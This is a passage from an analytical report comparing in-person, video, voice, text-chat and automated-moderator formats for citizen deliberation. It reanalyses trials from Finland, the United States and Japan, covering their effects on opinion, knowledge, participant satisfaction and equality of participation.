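The researchers' conclusion may rest on good reasons that the averages do not show. Grönlund and colleagues also combined several statements on each theme into an index from 1 to 4, and describe the fuel index as more reliable than the single statements. Opinions moved less on these indices. The fuel index fell from 3.39 to 3.21, equivalent to 0.6 points on the 0–10 scale, or about half the fall on the single statements. If the analysis of formats used the indices, the gaps between formats may have been smaller too. But an index also varies less from person to person, so a smaller gap would not necessarily be less statistically significant.

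A second possibility is that the researchers treated non-significant differences as evidence of no difference. In an earlier abstract on the trial, Lindell and colleagues hypothesize that changes in opinion and in knowledge do not differ between formats. A study that predicts no difference needs an equivalence margin, but neither abstract mentions one. With a margin of half a point and the assumptions above, the averages would not establish equivalence for any pair of formats on any topic. With a margin of one point, several pairs would count as equivalent, but the average change among all participants was only 0.7 to 1.2 points, so a format that had almost no effect could also count as equivalent to the others.

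The full analysis may settle the matter, but it has not yet passed peer review. The October 2026 version of the chapter by Gelauff and colleagues describes the paper as under review and summarises its result as similar opinion shifts in all three formats.

### Why fuel might differ from drugs

The automated format may have fallen behind on only the two fuel topics because they were harder to discuss. Jäske notes that the drug questions were easier, while fuel taxation was difficult because it was technical. A group that gets stuck on the structure of fuel duty may benefit from a person who notices and gets people talking again. The software can prompt a silent group but cannot detect whether it has finished or is lost. This explanation fits the fuel price result, where 1.0 of the 1.4-point gap between the hotel and the automated format lies between Zoom and the automated format. It fits the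 diesel tax result less well, since about half of that gap lies between the hotel and Zoom. Four topics are also too few to establish that difficulty explains the pattern, and the fuel topics differed from the drug topics in other ways, including the clumsier survey statements and the direction in which opinion moved.

The larger shifts in opinion among the in-person groups also have several possible explanations. One is pressure to conform, but there is little evidence that groups simply moved towards the view most members already held. Participants began in favour of both fuel initiatives and against legalising cannabis, and on all three topics the in-person groups moved away from their starting side and further than the others did. Participants overall also reported little pressure to agree, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. People could still have followed a new majority that emerged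 during the weekend, or a few persuasive speakers.

### Knowledge

Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Before the event they got about 30 percent right, not much better than the 25 percent that guessing would produce. Afterwards they got a little over half right. (The Finnish text of the organisers' report states that over 55 percent of people answered every question correctly, but this is a slip. It is the average share of correct answers, as the report's Swedish summary states, and only a quarter of participants got the hardest question right.)

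Knowledge scores rose by 20 percentage points with the automated moderator, 26 on Zoom and 24 in person, or about 1.6, 2.1 and 1.9 more correct answers out of eight. If individual gains have a standard deviation of two questions, the 95 percent interval for a difference between formats is a little over five percentage points either way. The six-point gap between the two online formats is therefore at the edge of significance, and might not be significant if the figures were unrounded. On the same assumption, the interval for Zoom and in-person deliberation rules out a Zoom gain more than about three points below the in-person gain. For an organiser mainly concerned with whether participants learn the facts, human-moderated video looks like an adequate substitute for meeting in person.

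People in the hotel did not learn more than people on Zoom, so knowledge of these facts cannot explain any extra change in their opinions. Something the questions did not measure may explain it, such as a better understanding of how addiction affects families or how people in the countryside depend on their cars.

The results for individual questions also help show whether people learned from the booklet or from the discussion. The booklet answered six of the eight questions, and the share of correct answers to those six rose by 29 points on average. The largest rise, from 31 to 85 percent, was on the medical use of cannabis, which has been legal in Finland since 2008. On the other two questions, which asked for definitions of opioid substitution treatment and of a category of emissions in climate policy, the share rose by 13 points. People must have learned those answers elsewhere, perhaps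 from the experts, from one another or by looking them up. Much of the learning, but not all of it, seems to have come from reading, although the two definitions may have been harder than the other questions. Participants also had the booklet throughout the event, so some of the gain may reflect a recent look at the right page.

### How participants rated the discussions

Participants' ratings differed more consistently between formats than their opinions did. The share who were very or fairly satisfied was 83 percent with the automated moderator, 93 percent on Zoom and 95 percent in person, a statistically significant difference. The share who were *very* satisfied was much higher in person (70 percent) than on Zoom (46 percent) or with the automated moderator (39 percent).

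Jäske reports significant differences in the quality of the discussion. Participants in the automated format were the least likely to feel that they had an important role, dared to say what they really thought and were heard by others. They also gave the lowest ratings to how well people justified their opinions. Zoom and in-person participants differed less from each other, although that analysis was also unfinished.

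Participants rated the automated moderator as the least even-handed, even though it applies the same rules to everyone. They may have been judging how speaking time was shared more than the rules themselves, since a queue that anyone can join still gives more time to people who keep joining it. Jäske notes that the human moderators had to do a lot to encourage quiet people and restrain loud ones.

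These ratings are low only compared with those for the other formats. Across all participants, average agreement was 9.1 out of 10 that others had listened to them and 8.0 that people usually gave reasons for their opinions. Grönlund and colleagues describe the ratings as very positive in every format. The ratings also don't show that people in the automated groups gave worse reasons. A 45-second turn leaves little time to build an argument, which could have lowered both the quality of the reasons and people's impression of it. But participants who found the software awkward might also have rated everything else lower.

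The ratings contradict the early claim that format had no significant effect on participants' experience. The organisers' report corrects this claim, concluding that format did not affect people's opportunity to form an opinion but did affect how constructive and respectful the discussion was. It also states that those who met in person gained more understanding of other people's perspectives.

The team is studying that last point separately. *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, compares the three formats on perspective-taking, attitudes to democracy, political trust and people's confidence that they can influence politics. Its abstract gives no results. For another companion study, *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Huttunen surveyed 20 of the human moderators to compare their views of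 the discussions with those of participants. The comparison may show whether these moderators, whom the automated format lacks, notice when people feel left out.

### Gaps in the design

The organisers describe no control group that answered the surveys without deliberating. This matters less for comparing formats, because each format serves as a comparison for the others and the news affected all of them, than for judging how much of the effect a cheaper format retains. If falling petrol prices had reduced everyone's support for the fuel price initiative by 0.4 points that month, the automated deliberation would have had no effect on that topic, and the hotel weekend would have had an effect of 1.4 points instead of 1.8. More than 1,600 volunteers did not take part. Surveying a few hundred of them twice would have provided a control group of equally willing people.

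It is also unclear how many people dropped out of each format, because Grönlund and colleagues report how many took part in each one but not how many the lottery assigned. The in-person group was the smallest. If people knew their format before deciding whether to come, some who would have joined a video call may have declined the trip to Helsinki. Drivers from remote areas might be both less willing to travel and keener on cheap fuel. That would fit the in-person group's lower initial support for the fuel initiative, though a difference of half a point could easily arise by chance. Jäske reports that few people failed to turn up, which limits how much dropout could have biased the comparison.

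Participants completed three surveys before the event, but the published results give only one "before" figure for each question. The results therefore do not show whether some of the in-person group's greater change happened while people were reading at home, before anyone met.

Averages also don't show how opinions were distributed. Herne and Grönlund report that opinions became less polarised in all three formats, and Backström and colleagues describe the pattern as similar across them, but neither abstract gives figures. The organisers have not published gross opinion change by format, so many people in the automated groups could have changed their minds about the fuel price in opposite directions, leaving only a small net change. Participants were surveyed only once after the event, immediately afterwards, so the trial cannot show whether their opinions lasted or whether the larger change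 in the in-person groups had faded a few months later.

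## Other randomized trials of in-person against online deliberation

The Finnish trial had no group that only read the booklet, so it cannot show how much of what people gained came from discussion and how much from reading. An earlier American trial, the Community Forum, did have such a group. The American Institutes for Research (AIR) ran this five-arm randomized trial between August and November 2012 for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports the main results. The Community Forum is the healthcare trial from Gastil's review. James Fishkin co-wrote the paper, and one of the methods tested was an online version of his deliberative poll.

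Participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the medical evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits.

### The five arms of the Community Forum

| Method | Setting | Time | Planned group size | Experts | Case studies | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session (Brief Citizens' Deliberation) | In person | One session of 2 hours | 12 | None | 1 | 309 |
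| Hybrid (Community Deliberation) | In person, with a written forum in between | Two sessions of 2.5 hours a week apart, plus about 1 hour online | 12 | Two, in the forum | 2 | 292 |
| Online (Online Deliberative Polling) | Live, by voice | Four weekly sessions of 75 minutes | 12 | Three, recorded | 1 | 262 |
| Panel (Citizens' Panel) | In person | 20 hours over two and a half days | 24–30 | Seven, live | 5 | 98 |
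| Reading only | At home | About 1 hour | – | None | None | 377 |

Everyone received the same plain-language reading on medical research and the quality of healthcare. One of the case studies, which every group discussed, compared a regional hospital that treats many patients with a local hospital that treats few.

AIR recruited 1,774 people in Chicago, Sacramento, Durham and Silver Spring through commercial recruitment firms. All of them needed internet access, even those who would meet in person, so that access could not distort the comparison. The researchers thought that only a small and unusual group would agree in advance to whichever of the four methods they were assigned, so they asked people to accept at least two. About a third were willing to use any of the four. The researchers then assigned people at random to deliberate or to read, and assigned each deliberator at random to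 one of the methods that person had accepted. Deliberators as a whole are therefore comparable to readers, but the groups using each method are less exactly comparable to one another, because someone who refused a three-day panel could not be assigned to one.

Assignment was also not fully random. The deliberation groups filled up first, so a small number of late recruits, many of them not from minority groups, all went to the reading arm. The researchers used weights to correct for this imbalance. Of those assigned to read, 91 percent took part, compared with 75 percent for the short session, 74 percent for the panel and 68 percent for each of the other two methods. People who turned up to deliberate were probably keener on average than those who took part in the reading arm, which may exaggerate the benefit of discussion.

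### Knowledge and attitudes

The knowledge test had seven questions, all based on the reading. The share of correct answers rose by 8.1 percentage points among people who only read, 10.7 online, 11.6 in the hybrid, 12.5 in the short session and 17.2 on the panel. The average gain across the four deliberation methods was about 1.5 times the gain from reading alone. Carman and colleagues see this as a clear effect of deliberation and contrast it with Muhlberger and Weber's 2006 results from the Virtual Agora project, which studied how information and discussion affect political knowledge.

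The next table shows how much more each method changed people than reading did, adjusted for their starting scores and personal characteristics. Attitudes are on a 1-to-5 scale, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from reading.

| Change beyond reading alone | Short session | Hybrid | Online | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (percentage points) | +4* | +3 | 0 | +7* |
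| Knowing about medical evidence is important | +0.04 | +0.11* | +0.14* | +0.27* |
| Research matters more than the doctor's knowledge of the patient | +0.19* | +0.22* | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Evidence should come before preferences | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.23* |
| Insurers should require high-volume hospitals for children's heart surgery | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Hospitals should need a high success rate to keep doing such surgery | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
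| Doctors at low-volume hospitals should say if others do better | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The paper also gives a combined effect for all the methods, which is the sum of the four separate effects. For knowledge this sum is 0.14, which could be misread as an effect of 14 percentage points, twice that of the best method. The average effect of a method on knowledge was 3.5 points, or about a quarter of one question. The combined figures for the six attitudes also match the sums, apart from rounding.

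Attitudes hardly changed. People already averaged 4.4 out of 5 on the first statement before the trial, so they had little room to move. Carman and colleagues suggest that the hospital case had little effect because it was a real moral dilemma. Participants imagined themselves as town councillors, for whom sending patients to the better hospital also meant taking business from the local one. Gastil reports that attitudes to the two kinds of hospital shifted, but the trial found no significant change on any of the three hospital statements. He calls the trial's differences "quite small" and asks whether a panel lasting several days is worth its cost when organisers could send people a booklet instead.

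### How much of this is due to format

The panel had the largest effects, but its participants spent ten times as long deliberating as those in the short session, worked through five case studies instead of one and questioned seven experts in person. Any of these differences could explain the larger effects. The 98 participants were also split into only four panels of about 24, so one unusually good or bad weekend could have changed the result. The hybrid doesn't isolate the effect of writing either, because everyone who took part in its forum also attended its meetings.

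Comparing the short in-person session with the online groups is the closest test of format. Both had the same reading, case study and planned group size. The online groups had more than twice as much time and heard from three experts, both of which should have helped. Even so, the people who met in person for two hours learned more. The gap is 1.8 points in the raw scores and 4 points after adjustment. The adjusted gap is larger because the online participants started three points lower, which should have made it easier for them to improve.

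In this paper, Carman and colleagues compare each method only with reading. They published direct comparisons of selected methods in a separate report in 2014. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about four points either side of the adjusted gap, so the in-person advantage is borderline statistically significant.

The advantage, if real, may have little to do with being in the same room. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, describe the moderation as active in the short session, but minimal and done by students in the online groups. The online groups also went through the reading in their first two meetings, at least two weeks before their last one, and may have forgotten some of it by then. The test covered only the reading, so it did not measure anything they learned from the experts.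 The trial still suggests that more hours and more experts don't necessarily make up for whatever an online format loses.

Attitudes show no similar advantage for meeting in person. The online groups moved further on the importance of medical evidence, and the in-person groups moved further on research versus the doctor's knowledge. The six shifts, added together regardless of direction, total 0.56 points for the short in-person session and 0.45 online. Chance alone would produce about 0.35, so opinions changed very little in either format.

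The two formats differed most on whether hospitals should need a high success rate to keep operating on children. The short session moved people 0.14 points towards disagreeing, and the online groups moved them 0.09 points towards agreeing. Neither shift differs significantly from the change among readers. The gap between the two shifts is 0.23 points, more than two standard errors, but it would not be significant after correcting for the six attitudes examined, so it may well be due to chance.

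Participants also rated how much the experience had affected them, on a scale from 1 to 4. The online groups gave the lowest average rating, 3.0, compared with 3.2 for the short session and 3.4 for the panel. They also rated the event's value slightly lower (3.5, against 3.6 and 3.7). The order resembles the one in Finland.

### Who did the talking

Showers and colleagues used the transcripts to measure how evenly people took part. For each session they calculated a Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if everyone contributes the same amount and 1 if one person does all the talking. For a session with N people:

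G = (N + 1)/(N − 1) − [2/(N(N − 1)x̄)] × Σ PᵢXᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the amount person i contributes, x̄ is the average amount, and Pᵢ is the person's rank, with 1 for whoever contributes most. If three people speak 300, 200 and 100 words, the average is 200, the sum is 1 × 300 + 2 × 200 + 3 × 100 = 1,000, and the index is 2 − 1,000/600 ≈ 0.33.

| Setting | Average attendance | Inequality in number of contributions | Inequality in number of words |
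|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, in person | 13.0 | 0.329 | 0.351 |
| Hybrid, in-person meetings | 11.8 | 0.335 | 0.368 |
| Panel, in person | 24.3 | 0.400 | 0.448 |
| Online, by voice | 9.5 | 0.362 | 0.439 |
| Hybrid forum, all participants | – | 0.754 | 0.702 |
| Hybrid forum, only those who posted | – | 0.316 | 0.467 |

Showers and colleagues' conclusion that live online discussion was "on par" with meeting in person holds only for the comparison with the panel, which had more than twice as many people in a session. Participants' word counts were significantly less equal in the online groups than in the short session and the hybrid meetings, which were much closer to the online groups in size. Light moderation could again be the reason, since an active moderator would have drawn out the quiet participants.

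The forum was optional, and most of the inequality in participation came from people who never posted. Those who did post did so about equally often, but some wrote far more words than others. When the same people met in person, their inequality index for words was only 0.345. They were the more talkative members of their in-person groups, so the forum mostly gave people who already spoke up another place to do so. However, the forum's main purpose was to let participants put questions to the experts, and people might use a forum designed for debate differently.

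The paper also suggests that writing helps women take part equally, but the correlations it reports for speech and writing are close. Among people who posted, being a woman was correlated with using fewer words both in person (−0.135, significant) and in the forum (−0.080, not significant). The in-person figure covers two meetings per group, which makes significance easier to reach. Women's average contribution was, if anything, relatively shorter in the forum.

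The evidence on race is also mixed. Being Black correlated with speaking fewer words both online (−0.134) and, almost equally, in the short in-person session (−0.127). Showers and colleagues report that the gap remained only online after they controlled for age and education. They suggest that weaker moderation may have caused it, but call the finding provisional.

Participants' ratings of how equal the discussion was matched the transcripts fairly well. They rated the short session and the hybrid meetings the most equal, the panel the least, and the online groups in between. This gives some reason to take seriously the Finnish participants' complaints about unfairness in the automated groups. Such ratings may not be reliable for every group of people, however. In all but one method, Black participants rated the discussion as more equal than white participants did, even though they usually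 spoke less.

### A small experiment with typed discussion

Min's experiment with students was much simpler. In May 2006, at a large university in the American Midwest, he randomly assigned students to a conference room, a chat room or a control group. The issue was whether the university should let students carry concealed handguns on campus. Both discussion formats lasted 90 minutes, used groups of seven to ten and had the same moderator and materials, which makes the comparison cleaner than any in the Community Forum. However, some students failed to turn up or changed their session at the last minute, so the final groups did not exactly match the random assignment.

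Participants in the online chat all typed in the same computer lab. They used their real names but sat where they could not tell who in the room was writing. The experiment therefore tests the effects of typing without seeing faces, not of taking part from home.

Opinion barely changed in either format. On a scale from 1 (strongly against allowing guns) to 7, the average went from 1.52 to 1.41 among the 27 people in the conference room and from 2.13 to 2.17 among the 24 in the online chat room. Only 13 of the 51 changed their answer, and most of them moved further towards the side they were already on.

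Min concludes that the ideological nature of the issue may have discouraged people from switching sides. Another possible reason is that students in the conference room began, on average, half a point from the bottom of the scale, so their average could not have fallen much, however persuasive the discussion was. The in-person and online averages also differed by 0.6 points before anyone spoke, which is four times the difference in how much they changed. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether format affects opinion.

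The similar knowledge scores are weak evidence that the two formats taught students equally well. Both groups read the materials immediately before the discussion, while the control group read nothing. In the Community Forum, people who only read gained about two thirds as much knowledge as those who also deliberated. If the same was true of Min's students, the two groups would have scored similarly even if the online group had learned nothing from its typed discussion.

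Students' confidence in their ability to take part in university politics, on a scale from 3 to 21, averaged 16.0 in person, 15.3 online and 12.4 in the control group. The 90 percent interval for the difference between in person and online is about −0.5 to 1.9 points, so deliberating by typing may have produced anywhere from about half to all of the in-person gain over the control group.

The formats differed more clearly in how people treated one another. Students rated respect for differing views at an average of 6.2 out of 7 in person and 5.0 online, a significant difference. They also rated the exchange of rational opinions lower online (5.6 against 6.2), but not significantly so. Min read the transcripts informally and judged the typed discussions more candid, direct and heated. This fits the earlier evidence that people are blunter when they type. The results also suggest that the quality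 of discussion can differ between formats even when the average opinion afterwards is the same.

### Precise and imprecise null results

The Community Forum is large enough to measure most differences between formats fairly precisely. It also provides estimates of the intraclass correlation, which the earlier worked example had to assume. These were mostly below 0.02. At 0.02, the 95 percent interval for the Finnish comparison of the hotel with Zoom would shrink from ±0.57 to about ±0.51. But the correlation could be higher on a topic that changes people's minds, because members of a group can't shift together much when their opinions barely change.

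Carman and colleagues also came close to setting an equivalence margin in advance. They planned the trial to detect differences of half a standard deviation between a single method and reading, because they thought smaller differences would probably not matter to sponsors choosing between methods with very different costs. By that standard, the short session and the online groups were equivalent on knowledge and on all six attitudes. But the standard is too loose, because an online format that added nothing to reading could easily meet it. Half a standard deviation on the knowledge test is about ten percentage points, which is more than any of the methods added to reading.

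The table compares the two studies. Each gap is the in-person change minus the online change, except for Min's knowledge scores, which he measured only after deliberation. The 90 percent intervals are calculated from the published figures, and those for the Community Forum allow for an intraclass correlation of 0.02.

| | Community Forum | Min |
|---|---|---|
| Formats compared | 2 hours in person, 5 hours online by voice | 90 minutes in person, 90 minutes of typed chat |
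| People analysed | 272 and 251 | 27 and 24 |
| Allocation | Random among the methods each person accepted | Random, with some no-shows and changes |
| Other differences | Length, experts, moderation, spread over weeks | Few |
| Knowledge gap | 4 percentage points (±3) | −2 percentage points (±6) |
| Opinion gap | Between −0.23 and 0.14 on six five-point statements (±0.10 to ±0.19) | −0.15 on one seven-point statement (no standard deviations published) |

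Min's null result on opinion comes from a small study of a question on which almost everyone already agreed. The Community Forum's results rule out a gap between formats of more than about 0.4 points on any attitude statement. But deliberation moved attitudes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in most cases, so the results are consistent with an online format keeping all of that effect or losing it. A topic on which people change their minds, as the Finns did about fuel, would help more than a larger sample. The Community Forum tested voice and Min tested text, so neither result carries over directly to the live video used in Finland.

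## Comparisons between separately run deliberative polls

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to formats. Organisers have run many more deliberative polls in a single format, so a cheaper approach is to compare two existing polls on a similar topic, one in person and one online. Each may have hundreds of participants from a national sample, and deliberative polls often change opinions, whereas the Community Forum and Min's experiment hardly changed them. But nobody randomly assigned the polls' participants to a format, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The events may also differ in their speakers, length and date.

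Comparing changes in opinion, and not just final opinions, doesn't fully solve this problem, because different kinds of people may respond differently to the same arguments. Take the proposal to ban cars from a city centre again, and suppose that format makes no difference at all. In either format, deliberation raises drivers' support from 3 to 4 out of 10 and everyone else's from 5 to 8. If more drivers join the online poll, the results look like this:

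| | Share who drive | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 50% | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Online | 70% | 3.6 | 5.2 | +1.6 |

The online format seems to have a weaker effect, but only because of who took part. A different mix of people could just as easily hide a real difference between the formats. A control group for each poll would not help, because it shows what would have happened without deliberation, not in the other format.

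### Two polls on American foreign policy

Luskin and colleagues compared the most closely matched pair, the first online deliberative poll and an in-person one, both held in the winter before the US invasion of Iraq. The polls covered military intervention, the promotion of democracy, trade, help for poor countries and the global environment. Participants in both received the same briefing documents, answered almost the same questionnaire and completed the final survey in the same week of January 2003.

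For the in-person poll, 340 people from a newly drawn random sample met in Philadelphia from 10 to 12 January and talked in 24 groups. The 280 online participants came from an existing panel run by Knowledge Networks, a market research firm that recruits people at random and gives them internet access in return for regularly answering surveys. They talked in 15 groups for an hour twice a week over four weeks, with a break for Christmas. They could hear but not see one another, and used software that showed who was speaking and who was waiting to speak. Experts answered the groups' questions on a website.

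The next table shows average opinions before and after deliberation, with the researchers' 0-to-1 scores multiplied by 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing foreign aid | 47.8 → 72.4 (+24.6*) | 31.2 → 41.1 (+9.8*) |
| Involvement in world affairs | 74.4 → 84.9 (+10.5*) | 66.5 → 68.4 (+1.9) |
| Fighting poverty and suffering | 58.9 → 68.3 (+9.4*) | 44.8 → 47.8 (+3.0*) |
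| Promoting democracy | 63.3 → 68.7 (+5.4*) | 51.1 → 53.6 (+2.5*) |
| Acting with other countries | 73.3 → 78.6 (+5.3*) | 73.5 → 74.8 (+1.2) |
| Protecting human rights | 70.1 → 72.7 (+2.6*) | 58.4 → 63.0 (+4.6*) |
| Fighting terrorism | 80.0 → 82.1 (+2.1*) | 80.5 → 80.0 (−0.5) |
| Free trade | 49.2 → 47.8 (−1.4) | 34.8 → 39.6 (+4.7*) |
| Protecting the environment | 77.8 → 77.1 (−0.7) | 68.6 → 71.5 (+2.9*) |

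Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* announced that the online results "closely match" the in-person ones. They match fairly well in direction but not in size. The nine changes in opinion, added together regardless of direction, total 62 points in person and 31 online, although opinion moved further online on human rights, trade and the environment.

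The finding that the size of the change differed significantly on eight of nine topics assumes that participants are independent of one another. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the standard errors would be about a third larger. The differences on democracy and trade would no longer be significant, and those on terrorism and the environment would be borderline. The differences on foreign aid, involvement in world affairs, fighting poverty and acting with other countries would remain significant, and all four show more movement in person.

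Luskin and colleagues also estimated the effects by comparing deliberators with people who only answered the survey. They could do this for only six topics because the in-person control group answered fewer questions. Only one of the six differences between formats was significant by the usual standard, but these estimates are less precise because they compare different people instead of the same people twice. The gaps between deliberators and controls on the six topics total 39 points in person and 20 online, so the online effect is also about half as large by this method.

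The results for knowledge favour meeting in person even more clearly. On the nine questions that both groups answered, the share of correct answers rose from 35 to 47 percent in person and from 37 to 41 percent online. The in-person participants did not start out better informed, so prior knowledge does not explain their larger gain. The online participants spread eight hours of discussion over more than a month and may have forgotten some of what they read at the beginning. In Finland, by contrast, people on Zoom learned about as much as people in the hotel, so the small online gain in 2003 may have had more to do with the design of that poll than with being online.

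### Different people before the discussion

The two groups' opinions differed before they deliberated. On seven of the nine topics, the in-person participants started 8 to 17 points higher, indicating more support for foreign aid, human rights, free trade and involvement in world affairs. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between the groups in how far opinion moved.

Some of the gap probably reflects who was willing to spend a weekend in Philadelphia discussing foreign policy. The in-person participants started at 74 on involvement in world affairs, while their control group, a separate random sample, averaged 68. The online participants started at 67 and their controls averaged 65. The comparison is imperfect because the controls answered at the end of the process. The two control groups also differed from each other, averaging 67 and 58 on human rights, although both were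 supposed to represent the country. The samples or the way the organisers surveyed them must therefore account for some of the gap.

Selection could bias the comparison of formats in either direction. People who already cared about the rest of the world may have been more open to arguments for foreign aid, which would exaggerate the effect of meeting in person. But they also had less room to move up the scale on most topics, which would hide part of that effect.

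The foreign aid question shows why the direction of change is a weak test for anyone who wants to use the results. Participants chose between reducing aid (0), keeping it the same (50) and increasing it (100). Support rose significantly in both formats, so the two polls match by the weakest standard. But the in-person average ended at 72, well on the side of more aid, while the online average ended at 41, still on the side of less. The gap between the groups grew from 17 to 31 points. A researcher would label a model's answer quite differently depending on which average they took as the considered American view.

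### Why opinions changed in the two polls

Luskin and colleagues also examined whether people changed their minds for similar reasons. They used this model of each person's change on a topic:

change in opinion = a + b × knowledge afterwards + c × (own starting opinion − group's average starting opinion)

If learning drove the overall shift, the people who ended up knowing most should have moved furthest in the same direction, and b should have the same sign as the shift. b had that sign and was statistically significant on five of the six topics where online opinion changed, but on only one of the seven where in-person opinion changed. Online participants learned less overall, but their knowledge was more closely linked to their changes in opinion.

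The researchers suggest that this happened because the weekend in Philadelphia fell just before the decision to go to war. The discussions there seemed more partisan and more focused on Iraq, while the knowledge questions barely covered the war. The online discussions were spread over the preceding weeks and seemed calmer. If so, the difference came from timing as much as from format. It is also unclear whether learning caused the changes online, because people who scored well afterwards may have been well informed from the start.

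The groups' movements give some support to the idea that meeting in person pushes people towards extremes, but this depends on the point from which extremity is measured. Measured from the middle of the scale, groups became more extreme in 65 percent of cases in person and 48 percent online. Measured from the average opinion of all participants in the same format, the figures were 40 and 39 percent. Under the first measure, a group counts as more extreme whenever it joins a general shift away from the middle, so the figure will be higher in the format where opinion shifted more. The second measure largely removes the effect of that shift, and almost all of the difference between the formats disappears.

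In a later conference abstract on the same pair of polls, Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar wrote that they expected the online effects to be "similar but smaller". This describes the results better than calling them a close match. In their 2004 paper, they were optimistic that longer online deliberations would eventually have larger effects than a weekend in person. That may be true, but in the Community Forum, more than twice as much time online did not produce larger effects.

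### What "on par" meant in Japan

The 2003 software needed human moderators, but the Stanford platform does not. An early test of the Stanford platform was an April 2020 poll on solar energy in Tokyo. According to Stanford's *Tokyo-city wide online Deliberative Poll*, the Asian Energy Studies Centre at Hong Kong Baptist University led the project, with partners in Kyoto and Texas. The platform's designers concluded in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) that it had performed "on par" with an earlier in-person deliberation on a very similar topic.

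In their 2026 chapter, Gelauff and colleagues explain that "parity" means participants were similarly satisfied with the two formats. It does not mean that they reached the same opinions, learned as much or reasoned as well. The 2023 chapter also reports preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally on the platform than in person. Neither finding shows whether the two formats would have led to the same views on solar power.

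Satisfaction is a poor substitute for the other outcomes. People who experience only one format have nothing to compare it with, and most people who finish a deliberation say they enjoyed it, so ratings near the top of the scale leave little room for differences between formats. Even so, satisfaction was clearly lower in the automated format than in person when the Finnish researchers assigned people at random. This result deserves more weight than the Japanese one because the same kinds of people discussed the same topics in the same month in both formats.

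The earlier Japanese event was probably the national poll on energy policy of August 2012, which Siu and Wakao, in *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform*, also compare with the Tokyo poll, using transcripts. The two differ in many ways other than format:

| | In-person poll, 2012 | Online poll, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Japan | Tokyo |
| Topic | National energy policy, including nuclear power | Solar power in Tokyo towards 2030 |
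| Participants | 285 | 157 assigned to rooms |
| Purpose | The government commissioned it before a national decision | A university research project |
| Moderator | Human | Automated |

Both polls were about energy, but their topics differed. The 2012 poll took place the year after the Fukushima nuclear accident. *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The online poll, about where Tokyo might get more solar power, is unlikely to have provoked such strong feelings. It also took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people stuck at home may have welcomed a conversation more than usual. Similar satisfaction could mean that the formats were equally satisfying, or that an easier topic made up for a less satisfying format.

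Participants also spent little time on the platform. Gelauff and colleagues report that 2.8 hours of discussion were scheduled per person, but the 157 participants spent 256 hours in the rooms in total, an average of 1.6 hours each. This average includes people who left early or missed sessions. The poll did show that strangers could complete a deliberation without a human moderator and be satisfied with it, which was not obvious in 2020.

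### America in One Room: Climate and Energy

America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a much larger poll held on the platform in September 2021, provides stronger evidence that automated deliberation changes opinions. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 962 people who deliberated in 104 groups and 661 who only answered the surveys. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, drew both samples from the same panel.

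Participants answered 72 questions about climate and energy policy before and after deliberation. Their average answer changed significantly on 66 of them, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, but most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants.

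The figure of 66 shows how widespread the changes were but not how large. With 962 people and the standard deviation of 2.5 assumed for Finland, an average change of only 0.16 points on a 0-to-10 scale would be significant, though the threshold would be slightly higher after allowing for groups. The count also does not subtract changes in the control group. In a stricter comparison, deliberators changed significantly more than the controls on 22 of 27 questions on which the parties were especially far apart.

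#### The policy score

Fishkin and colleagues combined these 27 questions into a score for each person, calculated as follows:

1. Select every question on which at least 15 percent of Democrats and at least 15 percent of Republicans chose opposite ends of the scale (0 and 10).
2. Reverse the answers where necessary, so that 0 always means most favourable to climate action and 10 least favourable.
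3. Average the person's 27 answers.

Suppose the score used three questions instead of 27, and someone rated expanding wind power 8 out of 10, keeping coal plants open 6 and a carbon tax 7. The ratings for wind power and the tax are subtracted from 10, giving 2 and 3, so that lower numbers always mean more support for climate action. The score is then (2 + 6 + 3)/3 ≈ 3.7. If the person's answers to the same questions after deliberation give a score of 3, they have moved about 0.7 points towards climate action.

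Scores fell most among deliberators who had started out least favourable to climate action. The control group's average hardly changed, though members with extreme scores moved towards the middle, as random variation in answers would produce.

The researchers call the result depolarisation, which they define as the two parties' averages moving closer together. This can happen even if only one party moves. Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position, while people who started just on the Democrats' side of the middle moved further in the same direction. On most of these questions the two sides did not meet halfway, although the word "depolarisation" could suggest that they did.

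Because the researchers selected questions on which the parties disagreed, the score measures people's positions on the climate issues that divide the parties, not their opinions on energy in general. The researchers first tried a stricter rule, which also required at least half of one party to be on one side of the issue and at least half of the other party to be on the opposite side. Only nine questions qualified, and the researchers report that these gave similar but less precise results.

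#### A year later

The researchers surveyed the participants again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections to Congress. Opinions often fade after an event, and neither the Finnish trial nor the 2003 pair included a survey so long afterwards. The published analysis of this follow-up, however, concerns voting more than policy. It tests whether people who considered climate important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, and whether deliberation strengthened that link. In simplified form, the model is:

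support for Democratic control = a + b × deliberated + c × importance of climate + d × (deliberated × importance of climate)

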